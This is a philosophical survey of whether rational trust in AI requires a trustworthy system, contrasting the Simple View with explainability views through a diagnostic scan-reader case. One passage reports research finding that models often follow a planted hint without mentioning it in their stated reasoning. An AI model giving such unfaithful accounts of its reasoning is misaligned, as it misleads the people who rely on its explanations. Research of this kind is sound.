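# The Simple View of trust in AI: why rational trust is said to require a trustworthy system

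## Trust, reliance and explanation

Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists all study trust in artificial intelligence (AI). Psychologists mostly study when people trust AI systems and how they behave when they do. Philosophers ask what trust is, whether a machine is the kind of thing anyone can trust, and what makes trusting one rational. On the Simple View, whether trust is rational depends on whether the system deserves it. On a rival view, it depends on whether people can get an explanation they understand of why the system produced its output.

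Medical diagnosis is a standard example. Suppose an AI system analyzes a CT scan of a patient's chest and reports that a small spot in the left lung is probably cancer. The doctor can order a biopsy now, which carries risks, or repeat the scan in three months and perhaps lose time for treatment.

The information such a doctor has depends on the software. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) describes an experiment in which people reading X-rays first recorded their own diagnosis and their confidence in it. They then saw the model's yes-or-no prediction, a numerical confidence score and a heatmap, which is a coloured overlay marking the parts of the image that counted most towards the prediction. They could look at the original image again before settling on a final diagnosis. We can assume that the doctor with the chest scan also sees a prediction, a confidence score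 and a heatmap.

### Relying, trusting and being worthy of trust

If the doctor orders the biopsy because of the system's reading, the doctor relies on the system. To rely on something is to act on the assumption that it will work or happen, which doesn't require much confidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*, many philosophers follow Richard Holton in thinking that a person can rely on an event while doubting that it will occur, if they plan as though it will. People rely in this way on chairs, the weather and the corner shop still being there tomorrow.

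Most philosophers take trust to be reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what. On the older and more common accounts, the truster must also expect goodwill from the other party, or believe that the other party has a commitment or an obligation. These accounts apply easily to trust in people and groups, but awkwardly to trust in software.

Trustworthiness is different again, because it is a property of the thing trusted, while trust belongs to the person trusting. A hospital rule might oblige the doctor to follow readings that the doctor privately doubts, in which case the doctor relies on the system without trusting it. A polished interface might lead the doctor to trust a system that misses half of all early tumours. The staff might also leave a better system unused because none of them trust it.

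*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychological research, makes similar distinctions. It distinguishes between a system's actual trustworthiness, its perceived trustworthiness, the attitude of trust, and trusting behaviour, such as delegating a task or changing one's mind on the system's advice. Attitude and behaviour often diverge. In one cross-cultural study cited in the review, people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet revised their judgements about equally on the advice of either. A doctor's answers to a questionnaire about trust may therefore poorly predict what the doctor will do with the scan.

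The doctor's trust also needs a more definite object than "the system". Philosophers usually treat trust as a relation with three parts, in which a person trusts someone or something to do a task. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of trusting a neighbour to water your plant while you are away but not to look after your daughter. People also say they trust a neighbour without naming a task. Some philosophers think this two-part trust is the more basic kind, partly because an infant seems to trust its mother without any task in mind.

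The doctor has to specify what task they are trusting the system to do. *NV-Reason-CT* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that reads CT scans of the chest and abdomen and writes reports on them. On a public collection of chest scans labelled for 18 abnormalities, the model reached a macro-F1 of 0.614. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and averages the scores for each abnormality, which are lowered by both missed findings and false alarms. A model could earn that average by doing very well on one abnormality and badly on another, so the doctor can't tell from it whether to trust the model to spot an early tumour. Even "spotting tumours" is too vague. A system that flags nearly every suspicious spot but raises many false alarms may deserve trust when it finds nothing and much less when it reports cancer, as it has in the doctor's case.

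### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that people can trust software in a sense that goes beyond relying on it, and that they trust much simpler things too, such as the ground. Someone walking on firm ground thinks about other matters and pays no attention to their footing. On a muddy field full of gopher holes, the same walker tests each step but still has to put weight on the ground. The walker relies on the ground in both places, but trusts it only on firm ground, where they have stopped asking whether it will hold.

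Nguyen uses this contrast to define trust. To trust X to do P is to have "an attitude of not questioning that X will P". Someone with this attitude is disposed to accept immediately that X will do P, and to deflect questions about that acceptance. Dispositions come in degrees, so trust does too. A strong enough reason can briefly override these dispositions without destroying them. For example, someone who trusts a friend's knowledge of films may question one doubtful claim about a cast and still trust the friend about films.

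On Nguyen's account, people can think carefully about something and still trust it. A climber may inspect a rope, recall how often it has held, and on that basis decide to stop asking whether it will hold. A memory researcher can publish on how fallible memory is and still trust her own, provided that she acts on particular memories, such as the time of an appointment, without checking them. Similarly, a doctor could read critical studies of diagnostic AI and still trust the hospital's system. A doctor who re-examines every scan before acting on the system's reading relies on it to some extent, perhaps as a second opinion, but does not trust it in Nguyen's sense.

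Nguyen argues that people adopt this attitude because their attention is limited. To think about anything else, they have to settle some questions and leave them settled, much as they form an intention and then stop deliberating about it. This helps a doctor with a long list of scans, but it is also dangerous, because a doctor who stops questioning the system removes a check on its mistakes.

Philosophers in the older tradition reply that talk of trusting ropes and ground is loose or metaphorical. Their usual test is whether a person who is let down can feel betrayed, as by a friend, or only disappointed, as by a shelf. Nguyen accepts this test and points to earthquake survivors who say the ground betrayed them. Nguyen argues that trust brings outside things into a person's own functioning, so that their failure feels like the failure of one's own memory or hands. Nguyen proposes that this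 is one form of trust and that accounts based on goodwill or commitment describe another.

Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, doubts that the goodwill and commitment accounts are compatible with Nguyen's. The people of Königsberg are said to have arranged parts of their day around Immanuel Kant's punctual walks. On the goodwill and commitment accounts, they merely relied on Kant, who owed them nothing. On Nguyen's account, they trusted him once their reliance became unthinking. The accounts give opposite verdicts on the same case, which suggests to Viehoff that they compete. One could reply that the townspeople had one kind of trust and lacked the other. But then the word "trust" would no longer mark a single distinction between trusting and relying, which the accounts were meant to draw.

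Viehoff also describes an intermediate position that Nickel developed for medical AI. On this view, a doctor trusts a diagnostic system when they give it discretion over something of value and expect both that it will serve its purpose and that it ought to. All these accounts treat reliance as central to trust. Any account that allows the doctor to trust the system leaves open whether that trust is rational.

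### Why the system is opaque

A system is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output in the detail that matters to them. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) reports Burrell's well-known division of the sources of opacity into the scale and complexity of the system, the technical illiteracy of its users, and corporate or state secrecy. A hospital might address secrecy through contracts and illiteracy through training. Such illiteracy is fairly common. In *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026) surveyed 46 radiologists and trainees and found that 52% had no significant experience with machine learning.

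Complexity is a harder problem, because the people who build the system face it too. Programmers write the rules of ordinary software, but engineers who build a modern image reader write a training procedure instead. The procedure feeds examples through a network of simple numerical units, compares the outputs with the right answers, and repeatedly adjusts the strengths of the connections to reduce the error. Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, said of this process in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), "you're sort of growing it." NV-Reason-CT was trained on about 550,000 examples drawn from some 70,000 CT images, and its language model has around four billion adjustable numbers. The engineers can print out every one of these numbers, but they will not find a rule that a spot with ragged edges is suspicious, because whatever the network has learned about ragged edges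 is spread over many connections that also serve other purposes.

The training process is itself poorly understood. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes the opacity of the finished prediction function from the opacity of the learning that produced it. The doctor wants to know why this scan led to this answer, while an engineer may be just as puzzled about why training produced a network that answers this way. The large AI companies now employ teams to study the insides of their models, a field called interpretability. This work has made parts of some models understandable, but it does not yet give a doctor a full explanation of how a model read a particular scan.

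### Kinds of explanation

Explainability is the degree to which people can get a correct and understandable account of why a system produced an output. People call several different things "explanations", and some are much more likely to be correct than others.

Some models are simple enough to read. A short decision tree might check whether the spot is wider than eight millimetres, then whether its edge is irregular, then whether the patient smokes, and recommend a biopsy if all three are true. The tree itself explains its output, because a doctor can follow each step. Ketabi and colleagues place decision trees in a wider class of "self-explainable" models, which also includes large networks with extra components, added during training, that indicate where the model attends or which stored example a case resembles. Those components help a reader, but the rest of the network is no more readable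 than before.

Other explanations come from a separate procedure that engineers apply to an already trained model. The heatmap on the doctor's screen is usually of this kind. One common method, Grad-CAM, works out how sensitive the output is to different regions of the image and colours them accordingly. Other methods alter parts of the input and record how the prediction changes, or fit a simpler model that imitates the opaque one. Rudin, whose criticism *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* discusses, considers the name "explainability" misleading here, because an imitation can match the original's answers but compute them differently. If a heatmap is red over the left lung, the doctor can see that the network was sensitive to that region, but not whether the tumour's edge, a rib or a scanner artefact made the difference.

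Systems that generate language can also generate explanations of their own outputs. NV-Reason-CT writes out observations, possible diagnoses and uncertainties alongside its conclusion, as a radiologist might when thinking aloud. This form of explanation is the most like what a colleague would give, but Myronenko et al. warn that a plausible explanation does not by itself establish that the text matches the model's internal computation.

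Research on models' written reasoning supports the warning. In one common test, the experimenter adds a hint to the question and checks whether a model that follows the hint mentions it in its stated reasons. Models often follow the hint without mentioning it. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes earlier work in which models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than others, though that work used only one type of hint and one set of questions.

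Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step of a model's written reasoning mattered to its answer. They cut the text off just before a step and had the model finish it many times, which gave the probability V of reaching the original answer. They did the same from just after the step to get a probability Q, and defined the step's importance as Q − V. In one geometry problem, two sentences of self-checking looked much alike, but one left the probability unchanged and the other raised it from about 52% to about 94%. Other language models, given the text and asked to pick out the steps that mattered, did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what the data would have allowed. The study used fairly small models on mathematics problems, so the figures may not carry over to scans. They do show that someone can read a model's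 reasons without knowing why it answered as it did.

### What causes trust and what justifies it

It is easy to confuse what would lead the doctor to trust the system with when the doctor ought to trust it. Experiments and surveys can answer the first question, but counting the doctors who trust the system can't answer the second.

The confusion is natural in discussions of explanation, because doctors mention trust when they ask for explanations. When Ketabi and colleagues asked radiologists why they wanted a model to be explainable, the leading reason was to have confidence and trust in using it. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians, 88% of whom agreed that it is important for an AI system to explain its diagnosis. The survey also included false diagnoses with various kinds of explanation, and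 half of the participants trusted them. That figure alone does not show that the explanations caused the misplaced trust, which would require a comparison with false diagnoses that had no explanation. It does show that physicians can trust a wrong diagnosis even when it comes with an explanation. Everett and colleagues describe the evidence on whether explanations raise trust as mixed.

A company selling an AI system has reason to care about what causes trust, but the patient has more reason to care whether the doctor's trust in the system is deserved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trust justified when, for example, it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded when the trusted party is trustworthy. On this account, trust can sometimes be justified without being well-grounded. Simion and Kelp (2023) connect the two more closely in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, writing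 that rational trust "requires trustworthiness".

The Simple View holds that a user's trust in an AI system to do something is rational only if the system is trustworthy in doing it. The explainability view holds that such trust is rational only if the user can get a correct and understandable explanation of why the system produced its output.

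## What the Simple View claims

### The thesis

The Simple View says that a user's trust in a system S to do a task T is rational only if S is trustworthy with respect to T. For example, if an AI scan reader is not trustworthy at identifying early lung cancer, then no doctor's trust in it for that task is rational, however carefully the doctor decided to trust it.

This condition concerns only the system, not the user's training, beliefs or evidence. A senior radiologist and a first-year trainee who trust the same untrustworthy reader both violate it. The condition also applies task by task, so a doctor might meet it when trusting a reader to measure spots but not when trusting it to tell which ones are cancerous. The condition does not restrict reliance, and a doctor can sensibly use an untrustworthy reader as a prompt to look again at parts of a scan.

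Simion and Kelp say that trustworthiness comes in degrees, and that context determines how trustworthy a system must be before people can correctly call it trustworthy. They explain trustworthiness in terms of obligations that come from a system's function, but one can accept the Simple View and reject that explanation.

"Simple View" is a convenient label with no settled use in the literature, and Simion and Kelp do not use it. It refers to a claim about when trust is rational, which is different from "simple trust". According to *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò use "simple trust" for a noncognitive willingness to rely on a particular agent. They contrast it with "reflective trust", in which a person hands over a decision only after assessing how reliable the agent is at the task. A doctor with simple trust has not assessed the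 system's reliability, but still meets the Simple View's condition if the system happens to be trustworthy.

### The argument from adoption

Simion and Kelp reach the thesis in the introduction to their 2023 paper, which asks what makes an AI system trustworthy. They start from the idea that societies will get the full benefit of AI only if people trust it, and they think this idea is behind the millions spent on "trustworthy AI". If neither doctors nor patients trust a diagnostic system, they are unlikely to follow its recommendations, even where the treatment would help. Self-driving cars will never replace ordinary ones if the public does not trust them.

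According to the Simple View, rational trust requires trustworthiness. Presumably we should trust something to do a task when it is trustworthy with respect to that task, and in the best cases, our trust matches how trustworthy the thing is. So anyone who expects users to trust a particular AI system first needs to understand what makes AI systems trustworthy.

Simion and Kelp cite other people's work for their opening claim about adoption, which is empirical and probably too strong. In the study of AI moral advisers that Everett and colleagues reviewed, lower trust did not keep people from following the advice. In *Trustworthy AI*, a set of replies to their critics, Kelp and Simion (2024) claim more cautiously that people may well be unwilling to rely on AI systems they do not trust, and this is enough for the argument.

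The next step moves from trust to rational trust, but adoption requires only that people trust AI systems, whether or not their trust is rational. A good advertising campaign could persuade hospitals to adopt a poor scan reader. Simion and Kelp therefore need a further premise, perhaps that nobody should ask users to trust a system unless it would be rational for them to do so. Most people would grant this, but the argument then depends much more on what developers and governments can fairly ask of users than on the value of adoption.

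The thesis itself has less support. "Presumably" marks the claim about when we should trust as an assumption, and read literally, that claim does not support the thesis. If we should trust a system when it is trustworthy, then trustworthiness is enough to make trust appropriate. This leaves open whether trust in other systems can also be appropriate, just as a rule that doctors should biopsy spots above a certain size does not forbid them to biopsy smaller ones. Simion and Kelp presumably meant that we should trust a system *only* when it is trustworthy, which would support the thesis but nearly restates it.

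For the remaining idea, matching, they cite Onora O'Neill and J. Adam Carter. Carter's *Trust and Trustworthiness* is about cooperation between people. Suppose you trust a friend to repay a loan. The friend is trustworthy, but repays you this time only because a third party has threatened them. According to Carter, your trust failed even though you got your money back, because you were trusting your friend to repay you *through* being trustworthy. The truster can also be at fault. Someone who trusts foolishly might happen to pick the one honest person in a village of tricksters, and would deserve no credit even though that person does everything right.

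Carter holds that cooperation works as it should when both sides succeed through their own competence. He sets out separate norms for the truster's side. Trust is better if the other party takes care of things as entrusted, better if the truster trusts competently, and better still if the trust succeeds *because* of that competence. Trust can satisfy some of these norms and not others. Carter compares competent but unsuccessful trust to a justified but false belief, since both fall short of the ideal.

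On Carter's account, a doctor who competently trusts a bad scan reader falls short of the best kind of trust. It doesn't follow that the doctor's trust is irrational, just as a justified belief isn't irrational merely because it is false. Carter's account therefore supports the claim that *ideal* trust requires trustworthiness. The Simple View follows only if trust must meet this part of the ideal to be rational, and Simion and Kelp's introduction contains no argument for that. Their practical conclusion still holds, because even if rational trust required only good evidence that a system is trustworthy, people would need to know what trustworthiness is to look for that evidence.

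### Why trustworthiness is not enough

The Simple View holds that trustworthiness is necessary for rational trust, but not sufficient. Kelp and Simion make this clear in answering Fei Song, who objects that their account has the unwelcome consequence that AI systems can betray us. As they reconstruct the objection, it relies on the premise that if something is trustworthy, it is permissible to trust it. They reply that this premise is plainly false. A jokester could plant misleading evidence that a completely trustworthy person is untrustworthy. It would then be impermissible for anyone with that evidence to trust the person, even though the person deserves trust. Kelp and Simion compare this to the way a belief can be true without being justified.

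The same could happen at the hospital if the scan reader were excellent but a competitor circulated a convincing, fabricated audit in which the reader missed half of all early tumours. A doctor who had read the audit, had no answer to it and still trusted the reader would be reckless, even though the reader would serve the patients well. The audit is a defeater, which is information that removes a person's justification for a belief or for trust.

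This case also rules out the literal reading of the sentence containing "presumably". On that reading, we should trust a system whenever it is trustworthy, so the doctor should ignore the audit, which Kelp and Simion deny.

### Three readings of "requires"

The claim that rational trust "requires" trustworthiness could mean at least three things.

On the *correctness reading*, trust is correct only if the system is trustworthy. Correctness works here as it does for beliefs, which are correct if they are true, regardless of how the person came to hold them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such trust well-grounded. Correct trust can still end in disappointment. A trustworthy reader will occasionally report a cancer that turns out to be a harmless scar, and the doctor's trust was then correct but, in Carter's terms, unsuccessful.

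On the *justification reading*, trust is justified only if the system is trustworthy. This is a much bolder claim, because we ordinarily think a person can be justified but wrong. A defender might appeal to Timothy Williamson's view, which Carter uses as a model, that practical reasoning works well only when people act on what they know. Nobody can know that a scan reader is trustworthy unless it is, so if trusting well means acting on such knowledge, it requires a trustworthy scan reader.

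On the *evidence reading*, trust is justified only if the user has good reason to think the system is trustworthy, whether or not it actually is. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) combines elements of this reading with requirements on the system itself. It grounds rational trust in the system's capacity to meet the conditions for recognised authority, which include "demonstrated reliability" and transparency about its limitations. The word "demonstrated" matters because a system could be very reliable before anyone had shown that it was. Users may reasonably withhold trust from a system with opaque training data or a poor track record.

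Some philosophers would reject the evidence reading as too demanding. In *Trust, trustworthiness, and obligation*, Simion and Willard-Kyle (2023) argue that, roughly, if a norm requires someone to do something, we are entitled by default to trust them to do it. We need no positive reason to trust them, as long as we have no defeater. If this carries over to software, a doctor could start out entitled to trust a diagnostic system simply because it is supposed to detect tumours.

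The three readings of the Simple View have different implications when a user's evidence is misleading. Suppose that, for the decision a doctor faces, an AI reader counts as trustworthy if at least 85 of every 100 spots it reports as cancer are cancer. One reader gets 90 right and another gets 50. The doctor cannot check these figures and must rely on a validation report, which may be accurate or may, undetectably, give the other reader's figure. Because all three readings state necessary conditions, meeting those conditions shows at most that trust *can* be correct or justified, if its other requirements are also met.

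| | Good evidence: the report is accurate | Misleading evidence: the report is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy reader (90 in 100 right)** | The report gives 90. Correctness reading: can be correct. Justification reading: can be justified. Evidence reading: can be justified. | The report gives 50. Correctness reading: can be correct. Justification reading: can be justified. Evidence reading: unjustified. |
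| **Untrustworthy reader (50 in 100 right)** | The report gives 50. Correctness reading: incorrect. Justification reading: unjustified. Evidence reading: unjustified. | The report gives 90. Correctness reading: incorrect. Justification reading: unjustified. Evidence reading: can be justified. |

If the report is accurate, the choice of interpretation makes no practical difference. The doctor should trust the good reader, if other conditions allow, but not the bad one.

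The case of the good reader with the bad report has the same structure as the jokester case. The justification reading alone does not prohibit the doctor from trusting this reader, because the one condition it sets is met. But Kelp and Simion hold that such trust is impermissible, so anyone who adopts the justification reading and agrees with them about the jokester has to add a second condition about the user's evidence. On the resulting view, only the doctor in the table who has both a good reader and an accurate report can be justified in trusting the reader.

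Most of the argument over misleading evidence is about the doctor who trusts a bad reader because of a glowing report. On the correctness reading, the doctor has made a mistake but may or may not have been justified in making it. On the justification reading, the doctor was not justified, despite doing everything anyone could reasonably ask. On the evidence reading, the doctor may have been perfectly justified and merely unlucky.

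It is hard to tell which reading Simion and Kelp intend. They write of "rational" trust and of what we "should" do, which suggests the justification reading. But they also compare trustworthiness to truth and trust to belief, which suggests the correctness reading. On that comparison, trusting a bad scan reader is like believing something false, and most people think false beliefs can be justified. The default entitlement that Simion and Willard-Kyle defend also fits poorly with the justification reading. A scan reader that is supposed to detect tumours may be bad at it, and a doctor who had no warning of this would apparently still be entitled to trust it.

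The correctness reading is the easiest to defend, but it is rather modest, since hardly anyone would deny that trust in an untrustworthy system is misplaced. Taken literally, the Simple View is the justification reading, because it concerns rational trust and places the condition on the system.

### What becomes of explanation

On the Simple View, explanation matters to the extent that it helps make a system trustworthy or helps people find out whether it is.

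Companies and governments regularly include explainability in their published lists of features of trustworthy AI, alongside others such as safety and fairness. Simion and Kelp complain that the makers of these lists give no underlying reason for including one feature and leaving out another. They propose that a feature belongs on the list for a given kind of system if it helps the system do what systems of that kind ought to do. Explainability plausibly qualifies for systems that score people's creditworthiness, because someone whose mortgage application has failed needs to know why in order to improve their score, and supplying the reason is part of the system's job.

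Simion and Kelp think that a diagnostic system, by contrast, often need not be particularly explainable to patients. They argue that explanation is meant to produce understanding, and that laypeople will understand little or nothing of complicated diagnostics, however much explanation they get. This seems too pessimistic about patients, many of whom could follow the explanation that a spot has doubled in size since last year. The argument also does not apply when the user is a radiologist, who can understand a good deal about why a spot looks malignant.

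Explanations can also be evidence for or against trusting a system. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) distinguishes "intrinsic" trust, based on a system's observable reasoning process, from "extrinsic" trust, based on its external behaviour. A doctor might come to trust the scan reader because its stated reasons are the ones a good radiologist would give, or because it has been right about several thousand previous scans. But if a heatmap shows that the network is responding to a label in the corner of the image, the doctor has a reason to doubt the system that no accuracy figure would have supplied. A plausible but incorrect explanation of what the network did leaves the doctor in the same position as a false validation report would.

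How much this evidence matters depends on the reading. On the correctness reading, whether trust is correct does not depend on the doctor's evidence, so an explanation can only help the doctor find out whether to trust. On the evidence reading, an explanation may be what justifies the doctor's trust, particularly if the system is new and has no track record. Even then, the doctor needs good reason to think the system trustworthy, which a thorough enough trial could provide without any explanation.

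*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) finds that much of the earlier research on explainable AI assumes explanation comes before trust and makes it possible, for instance by letting users evaluate the logic of a decision. The paper questions whether this assumption is complete, since people may also need trust because explanation is difficult. The assumption is partly about what causes people to trust, which the Simple View leaves open. The two conflict only if one adds that trust without an explanation is irrational.

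Suppose two AI systems that read scans are equally trustworthy at finding early tumours, and a doctor has equally strong evidence about each from equally good trials. Only the first can correctly explain its readings. The doctor might prefer it for other reasons, such as being able to tell the patient more, but on the Simple View the missing explanation does not make trust in the second system any less rational. On the explainability view, only trust in the first can be rational.

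This example assumes that a system can be trustworthy without being explainable, which some philosophers dispute. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, describes a disagreement between Ning Fan, who holds that opacity disqualifies AI systems as appropriate objects of trust, and Baron (2025), who argues in *Trust, Explainability and AI* that we can appropriately trust unexplainable systems if we have a sound inductive basis for doing so. Fan's reply to Baron is titled *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness*. If explainability is necessary for trustworthiness, the Simple View implies that rational trust requires explainability too. Someone could therefore accept the Simple View, hold that nobody should trust an opaque scan reader, and disagree with Simion and Kelp only about what makes a scan reader trustworthy.

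## Whether a user can rationally trust an untrustworthy system

A person can have excellent evidence for something false, so a user can have excellent evidence that an untrustworthy system is trustworthy. Trusting the system then seems rational, but the Simple View implies that it isn't.

Suppose an AI scan reader labels suspicious spots on the lung as harmless or cancerous, and a doctor has to decide whether to cancel a biopsy whenever the label is "harmless". The hospital has run a large trial, in which 95 of every 100 spots the reader labelled harmless were harmless. The doctor studies the report, checks that the trial's patients resembled the hospital's own, and asks a statistician to review the methods. Neither finds anything wrong. But a clerk at the archive that supplied the scans had mixed up two sets of files, so the trial tested the reader on scans its developers had used to train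 it. Among new patients, only 70 of every 100 spots it labels harmless are harmless. No check that anyone could reasonably have asked for would have revealed the mistake.

A reader that misses so many tumours is not trustworthy at this task, so on the Simple View the doctor's trust in it is not rational. Suppose a second doctor, at another hospital, has a report with the same figures, but about a reader that really is right 95 times in 100. The two doctors have the same evidence, ask the same questions and make the same decision. On the Simple View, only the second doctor's trust can be rational, yet it is hard to say what the first doctor did less rationally.

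### The comparison with belief

Kelp and Simion themselves compare trust with belief. The jokester's victim deserves trust that nobody is justified in giving, just as a belief can be true without being justified. A critic can accept this but add that, on most views, a belief can also be justified without being true. If a clock has kept good time for years but stopped an hour ago, someone who glances at it has a justified but false belief about the time. If trust works like belief, the first doctor can be justified in trusting an untrustworthy reader.

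Suppose we reverse the jokester case, so that a swindler's accomplice fills the environment with misleading evidence that the swindler is perfectly honest, including forged references and planted testimonials. If misleading evidence can make it wrong to trust an honest person, it can apparently also make it permissible to trust a dishonest one. Kelp and Simion need to explain why such evidence can make trust impermissible but never permissible.

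They could find one by comparing trust with knowledge instead. Misleading evidence can destroy knowledge by giving people reason to doubt something true, but it cannot enable them to know something false. If rational trust resembled knowledge, no one could rationally trust either the jokester's victim or the faulty reader. This position is consistent, but it abandons the comparison with justified belief. It also leaves the first doctor in the same position as the person who glanced at the stopped clock, who does not know the time but is hardly irrational.

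### Trust as a bet

Rational choice theory offers a rival account on which the first doctor's trust is rational. In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, the sociologist James Coleman compares deciding whether to trust someone to deciding whether to place a bet. One of Coleman's examples is a manager at Hambros, a merchant bank in London, who took a call from a Norwegian shipowner. A shipyard in Amsterdam would not release the shipowner's ship until it received £200,000. The manager arranged the payment within minutes and without a contract. Hambros could have lost the whole sum, but it also stood to gain future business.

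According to Coleman, only three quantities matter to such a decision: the probability *p* that the other party will prove trustworthy, the gain *G* if they do, and the loss *L* if they don't. Someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk should trust if

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *L* / *G*.

In words, the odds of winning must exceed the ratio of what the truster could lose to what they could gain. Multiplying both sides by (1 − *p*)*G* gives an equivalent rule,

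*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*,

on which a person should trust when the expected gain is greater than the expected loss. Solving for *p* gives the break-even probability, *L* / (*G* + *L*).

For the doctor, *p* is the probability that a spot labelled harmless is harmless. Let the value of ordering the biopsy anyway be zero. Suppose skipping it gains 10 if the label is right, because the patient avoids an unnecessary procedure, and loses 90 if the label is wrong, because the doctor misses a cancer. The break-even probability is then 90 / (10 + 90), or 0.9.

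| Probability that the spot is harmless | Expected gain | Expected loss | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (what the doctor's evidence supports) | 9.5 | 4.5 | +5 |
| 0.9 (break-even) | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.7 (the true rate) | 7 | 27 | −20 |

The doctor expects to gain an average of 5 per patient but loses an average of 20. Over 100 such patients, the doctor expects to spare 95 a biopsy and miss 5 cancers, but actually spares 70 and misses 30.

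Coleman would call the doctor's trust rational, because *p* is the truster's own estimate and the doctor's estimate is above 0.9. A defender of the Simple View would say the trust is not rational, because a reader must be right at least nine times in ten to be trustworthy for a decision with these stakes, and this one isn't. The two sides could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about which row determines whether the trust is rational.

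An advantage of Coleman's rule is that people can follow it. The doctor can act on the true rate only through evidence about it, so in practice, following "trust only trustworthy systems" means trusting the systems that the evidence supports. A defender of the Simple View can reply that a standard need not be useful as advice. "Believe only what is true" doesn't help someone decide what to believe, but a false belief still fails to meet that standard. The reply is fair, but it concerns whether a belief is correct, while the dispute is about whether the doctor was rational.

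The betting view is also less lenient than it may seem, because the doctor needs good grounds for the probability. Coleman observes that people often know the possible loss quite well but the probability much less well, and that they seek information to move their estimate away from the point where the decision could go either way. The doctor's estimate of 0.95 is not far above the threshold of 0.9. Suppose the doctor thinks there is a probability *q* that some mistake has spoiled the trial and that the true rate is 0.7. The overall probability that a spot is harmless is then 0.95(1 − *q*) + 0.7*q*, which falls to 0.9 when *q* is 0.2. A doctor who saw a one-in-five chance of such a mistake would have no reason to prefer the reader's label to a biopsy, and one who had not considered the quality of the trial would not be entitled to the figure of 0.95. The original doctor meets the betting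 view's standard only because they looked into the trial and found no such mistake.

Pope (2024), in *The Conditions of Trust*, raises two objections to Coleman. The first is that trusting someone can't be the same as acting on that trust. Pope uses an example from the philosopher Thomas Simpson, in which a rich aunt promises to help her nephew if he ever falls on hard times. He never does, so he trusts her all his life without ever placing a bet on her. The second objection is that many bets aren't trust. If a farmer relies on a neighbour to bring in the hay, another neighbour with no stake in the matter may predict that the hay will get in, but this prediction isn't trust in the sense that the farmer's dependence is.

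Both objections count against defining trust as betting, but they do little to help the Simple View. A critic can define trust in some other way and still hold that it is rational for the doctor to act on it when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. The critic could also follow the political scientist Russell Hardin, who, as Pope reports, regards trust as a belief about the other party's trustworthiness and hence as an "evidentiary matter". Hardin's account of trustworthiness applies to people, since it involves valuing the relationship with the truster. But his idea that trust should be based on evidence does not depend on that account, and it favours the first doctor just as Coleman's view does.

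### Trust by default

For Coleman, a person must estimate the odds before trusting. Simion and Willard-Kyle think people often don't need such an estimate. In their view, people are entitled by default to trust someone to do what an operative norm requires, unless there is a defeater. This is a compromise between two extremes they find unattractive. If trust always required positive reasons, young children could not properly trust their parents, and pedestrians could not properly trust an unknown driver to stop at a red light. If trust never required reasons, people could properly leave their children with strangers and believe conspiracy theorists.

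Simion and Willard-Kyle defend this by arguing that norms generally work. People mostly stop at red lights and wait their turn in shops, partly from habit and partly because others punish offenders with honking horns and cold stares. They also cite the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and, if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. A purely self-interested responder would accept any amount, but proposers tend to offer something close to an even split, and responders tend to reject very unequal offers. Simion and Willard-Kyle take the responders to be enforcing a norm of fairness at their own expense. Enforcement weakens as it becomes more costly, and in the highest-stakes condition of one experiment only one of 24 responders rejected an offer. Still, people comply with norms often enough that trusting them to do so is reliable, and this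 reliability entitles the truster to trust them, even without knowing about it.

We can be entitled to trust even someone untrustworthy. Suppose a driver who habitually runs red lights is approaching a crossing in an ordinary-looking car. A norm requires drivers to stop, drivers generally do, and a pedestrian has no warning that this one might not, so the pedestrian is entitled to trust the driver to stop. Simion and Willard-Kyle accept the general point in their introduction, writing that we may be entitled to trust someone who isn't trustworthy, "as is the victim of a well-executed con".

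Simion and Willard-Kyle count something the truster is unaware of as a defeater only if the truster should have been aware of it. Someone who has lived in Glasgow for six years should know that pedestrians there constantly cross outside the designated crossings (if they do), and so is not entitled to trust them to use the crossings. The driver's bad habits are not a defeater of this kind, because the pedestrian has no such reason to know about them. Nor should the first doctor have known about the mixed-up files, although the verdict would change if the archive had sent the hospital a warning that nobody opened. If untrustworthiness always counted as a defeater, even when the truster could not know about it, no victim of a con would ever be entitled to trust.

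The default entitlement to trust may not extend to AI. Simion and Willard-Kyle note that artefacts are subject to norms arising from their functions, but their argument that norms work is about people, who, unlike a scan reader, form habits and dislike being glared at. Extending the argument would require showing that such software usually does what it should, perhaps because regulators and courts punish manufacturers when it doesn't. The extension would need stronger evidence when lives are at stake, since Simion and Willard-Kyle hold that even a small probability of a norm violation can then affect a practical entitlement to trust.

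The first doctor has a trial report, so they don't need a default entitlement. The remark about the con, however, does challenge the Simple View. Both this paper and Simion and Kelp's paper on AI begin from the idea that, in the best cases, people's trust matches the trustworthiness of whatever they trust. Simion and Willard-Kyle treat this match as an ideal that people with limited information often cannot reach, and allow that such people may still be entitled to trust. Simion and Kelp draw the stronger conclusion that rational trust requires trustworthiness. It is hard to reconcile the two papers by saying that trust can be entitled without being rational, because the entitlement in question is epistemic, and Simion and Willard-Kyle at one point describe a father's trust in his daughter as "rationally entitled".

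### Was the doctor excused?

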